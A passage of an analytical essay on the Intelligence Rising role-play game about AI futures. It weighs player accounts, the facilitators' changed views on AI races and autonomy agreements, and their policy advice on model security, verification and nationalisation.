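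All four evaluators helped to create Intelligence Rising. Surveys would be better evidence than facilitators' impressions, but players who report a change straight after a game may be excited, or polite to their host. A comparison group that spent the same afternoon in a briefing would help. Gordon, Haas and Michelson made a similar comparison in *Civic creativity role playing games in deliberative process*, between a role-playing game and a trivia game at budget meetings in New York. If players came out more worried about AI, this would show that the game communicates risk effectively, but not that they had become better judges of the risk.

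### Accounts from players and the press

Three players published their recollections of an online game that Gruetzemacher facilitated. The US team had led negotiations over six years of game time towards a treaty to stop most research on more capable AI. When China came close to a decisive advantage in cyber power, a US player agreed to ignore Alphabet's development of cyber weapons in breach of the treaty. Alphabet openly pursued AGI instead, and China attacked the company's headquarters.

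The US player found it unnerving how easily a slim chance of winning had outweighed the wish to cooperate. As the treaty collapsed, the player could not think of a response for about two minutes, and came away with a visceral sense that a mistake like that could lead to a catastrophe.

The person playing China concluded that opportunists who make token shows of goodwill and build power covertly can beat rivals who are open and mean well. This player had left a no-hacking promise out of a redrafted treaty, and the US player signed in a hurry without noticing. Someone else in the same session learned how fragile cooperation is, so an official could leave with either lesson.

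Players also described difficulties with the format. The US player was unsure whether the role had been a realistic American administration or an altruist who had got into government, and objected that the rules gave the teams no way to win together. The China player had played before and thought this was a little unfair on the others. All three seemed familiar with debates about AI safety, and none wrote as a government official.

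Axios based its March 2025 report on the preprint and an interview with Gruetzemacher. The article doesn't describe a session or quote any players, so it adds nothing about what participants learned. It is more useful as an example of how journalists may interpret the game. Axios wrote that the project validated "growing alarm among many observers" about runaway competition. But the designers built the game around competing teams, so reckless racing by players can illustrate that fear but does little to confirm it.

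### How the facilitators changed their minds

The facilitators have become much more afraid that a race to build advanced AI could cause a war. They believe radically transformative AI (RTAI) would give the first state to get it a decisive advantage, or at least appear to. If no treaty protects the independence of other states afterwards, a government that has fallen behind may feel justified in attacking, as teams in second place did in quite a few games.

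The facilitators have therefore put more weight on what a leading state promises to do after it wins. An agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments would weaken the motive for a last-minute attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues now think the best outcomes often require such agreements, though each side would have to accept that a form of government it opposes may last indefinitely.

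The facilitators have also grown more willing to accept China winning the race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. They describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, but would much rather see the West lose the race and keep its autonomy than see a global catastrophe. That preference is a value judgement that doesn't depend on the 43 games. The games are more relevant to the factual belief that China would take safety seriously if it led, but they are weak evidence for it because the players portraying China were mostly Westerners.

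An autonomy agreement would be difficult to enforce. Suppose China promises that if it develops RTAI first, it will let Western states build their own. Once China has RTAI, it may be strong enough to break the promise without consequences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the parties would have to build technical safeguards into the AI systems, then inspect one another's work to verify them. Each state would have to open its most sensitive national security projects to a rival, which the authors call unprecedented.

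The parties would also have to agree on what autonomy means. If China did not allow independent Western systems, Western states might have to use Chinese ones built around censorship and state oversight of citizens. China would face a similar problem if the United States won. Some governments may refuse to give up current ambitions, such as Russia's annexations or China's claim to Taiwan. The authors acknowledge that there is too little research on such agreements. They do not report how many games included an autonomy guarantee, so the games are better evidence for the danger than for the proposed remedy.

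The facilitators also changed their minds about how to influence the development and governance of AI. Watching governments and companies respond to local incentives convinced them that information and lobbying are not enough, and that someone has to change the incentives. If they are right, this is a problem for the game itself, because an official who leaves a session better informed will still go back to the same minister, budget and election calendar.

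The facilitators also now take chance more seriously, having seen so many games end on a roll of the dice. They cite Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers whose individual decisions probably prevented nuclear war, and warn that humanity may not be so lucky next time. They swing between optimism and pessimism about the outcome, but all of them have "very high confidence" that the world will be starkly different in 10 or 20 years.

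### Advice to governments

Gruetzemacher and colleagues advise decision-makers to allow for great uncertainty, even in plans for the next few years, and to expect rapid change. They base this advice mainly on outside literature, including a 2022 tournament in which experts and professional forecasters predicted AI capabilities and computing power for 2024 and 2025. Those forecasts all proved too low. The games add little support because their designers chose how fast AI would advance.

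The advice to secure AI models against theft has the most direct support from the games, in which players repeatedly discovered too late that a rival had stolen their work. The authors also cite outside research on protecting model weights. They compare a major theft to Nazi Germany seizing the American atomic bomb sites at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos in 1944, except that thieves today would not need to cross an ocean. The game's dice rolls aren't evidence of how often real thefts would succeed, but the advice doesn't depend on the exact odds.

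The authors also want governments to form a technically informed view of AI, independent of company lobbying. They welcome technically staffed AI offices and safety institutes, and they suggest making companies disclose more, if only to officials, because AI research has become more secretive. The games partly support this argument, since government players struggled to devise good regulation while firms worked hard to win them over. But the authors do not compare government teams that had expert advisers with teams that had none, so their proposed remedy rests on their own judgement.

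To deal with extreme risks, they recommend binding agreements backed by technical verification. They base this largely on the games, in which the few agreements on RTAI often broke down. As outside evidence that voluntary coordination was weak, they note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each published a different safety framework and made little visible progress towards a common one. Officials cannot learn from the games which inspections would work in a real data centre, because verification in the game just makes cheating harder.

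Their most contentious advice is to study nationalisation before a crisis. They suggest that the United States prepare legal options now, with "ample safeguards", so that a president could act at very short notice. These options might use the Defense Production Act, which they describe as a way for federal agencies to take control of firms critical to national security, or might require new legislation. They also want this planning to address the companies' concerns.

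In the games, governments often tried to take over firms only near the end. This supports planning ahead, but it does not show that nationalisation would work, since whether it succeeded in a game depended partly on the facilitators' rulings. The proposal for standing legal powers is therefore mainly the authors' judgement. It also carries risks, because a president might use the powers too soon, or a rival government might see the preparations as a reason to speed up. The authors' suggestion that governments consider strict regulation before there is a scientific consensus or compelling evidence of harm also relies on judgement.

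### Persuasion and practice

A vivid game can convince people of whatever its designers assumed. Players act out a decade in which AI keeps advancing, rivals race and the final step may be catastrophic. They never see what would have happened if progress had stalled or safety had been easy. People also tend to think an event is more likely once they can picture it. After an afternoon of play, an official may feel that one group's scenario is what will happen.

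The designers want some of this effect, since CSER lists making RTAI feel plausible among the game's purposes, and the sped-up timetable helps to do that. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the timetable with no intention of convincing players it was accurate. But players read in the introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, that the game will expose them to dynamics "representative of the future of AI tech development", which a newcomer could easily take as a forecast.

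Players frequently objected to a scenario in which a single company grows rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that these players may have had a realistic view of markets, but they discuss the objection under the heading of common misconceptions and suggest that players may have overlooked precedents such as the East India Company. Facilitators who treat disagreement as a misconception may miss cases where a player has correctly identified an error in the game.

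The best argument for playing anyway is that some decisions cannot be rehearsed in real life. A government may face the first deployment of RTAI only once and may be unable to reverse its choice. Avin and colleagues argued in 2020 that role play was a promising way to train people to think about "strategic mistakes that can be avoided today". Avin had made a modest case for such methods in *Exploring artificial intelligence futures* (2019), writing that no tool could reliably predict the future of AI, but that several could help people consider a wider range of futures and discuss them in a common language.

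Some governments have begun to practise with other exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members dealing with a simulated AI incident. The organisers based the exercises on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so participants could check the premises against a public document. Senior officials made time for these sessions, but their attendance alone is not evidence that the practice improves their decisions.

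The objection about persuasion is strong when the aim of a session is to make RTAI seem plausible, because the belief that RTAI will come soon and be dangerous needs evidence from outside the game. It is much weaker when the aim is to practise checking whether a partner is keeping a treaty, agreeing terms before the last hour and protecting secrets. Those skills will be useful to officials whether RTAI arrives in 2030, in 2060 or never.

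Facilitators could partly answer the objection by running some games in which AI progress is slow or safety is easy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would also like other teams to develop and run their own AI role plays so that researchers can compare the lessons. They think narrower games about specific risks, or longer and more structured exercises, could be the most useful for policymakers if AI keeps advancing quickly.
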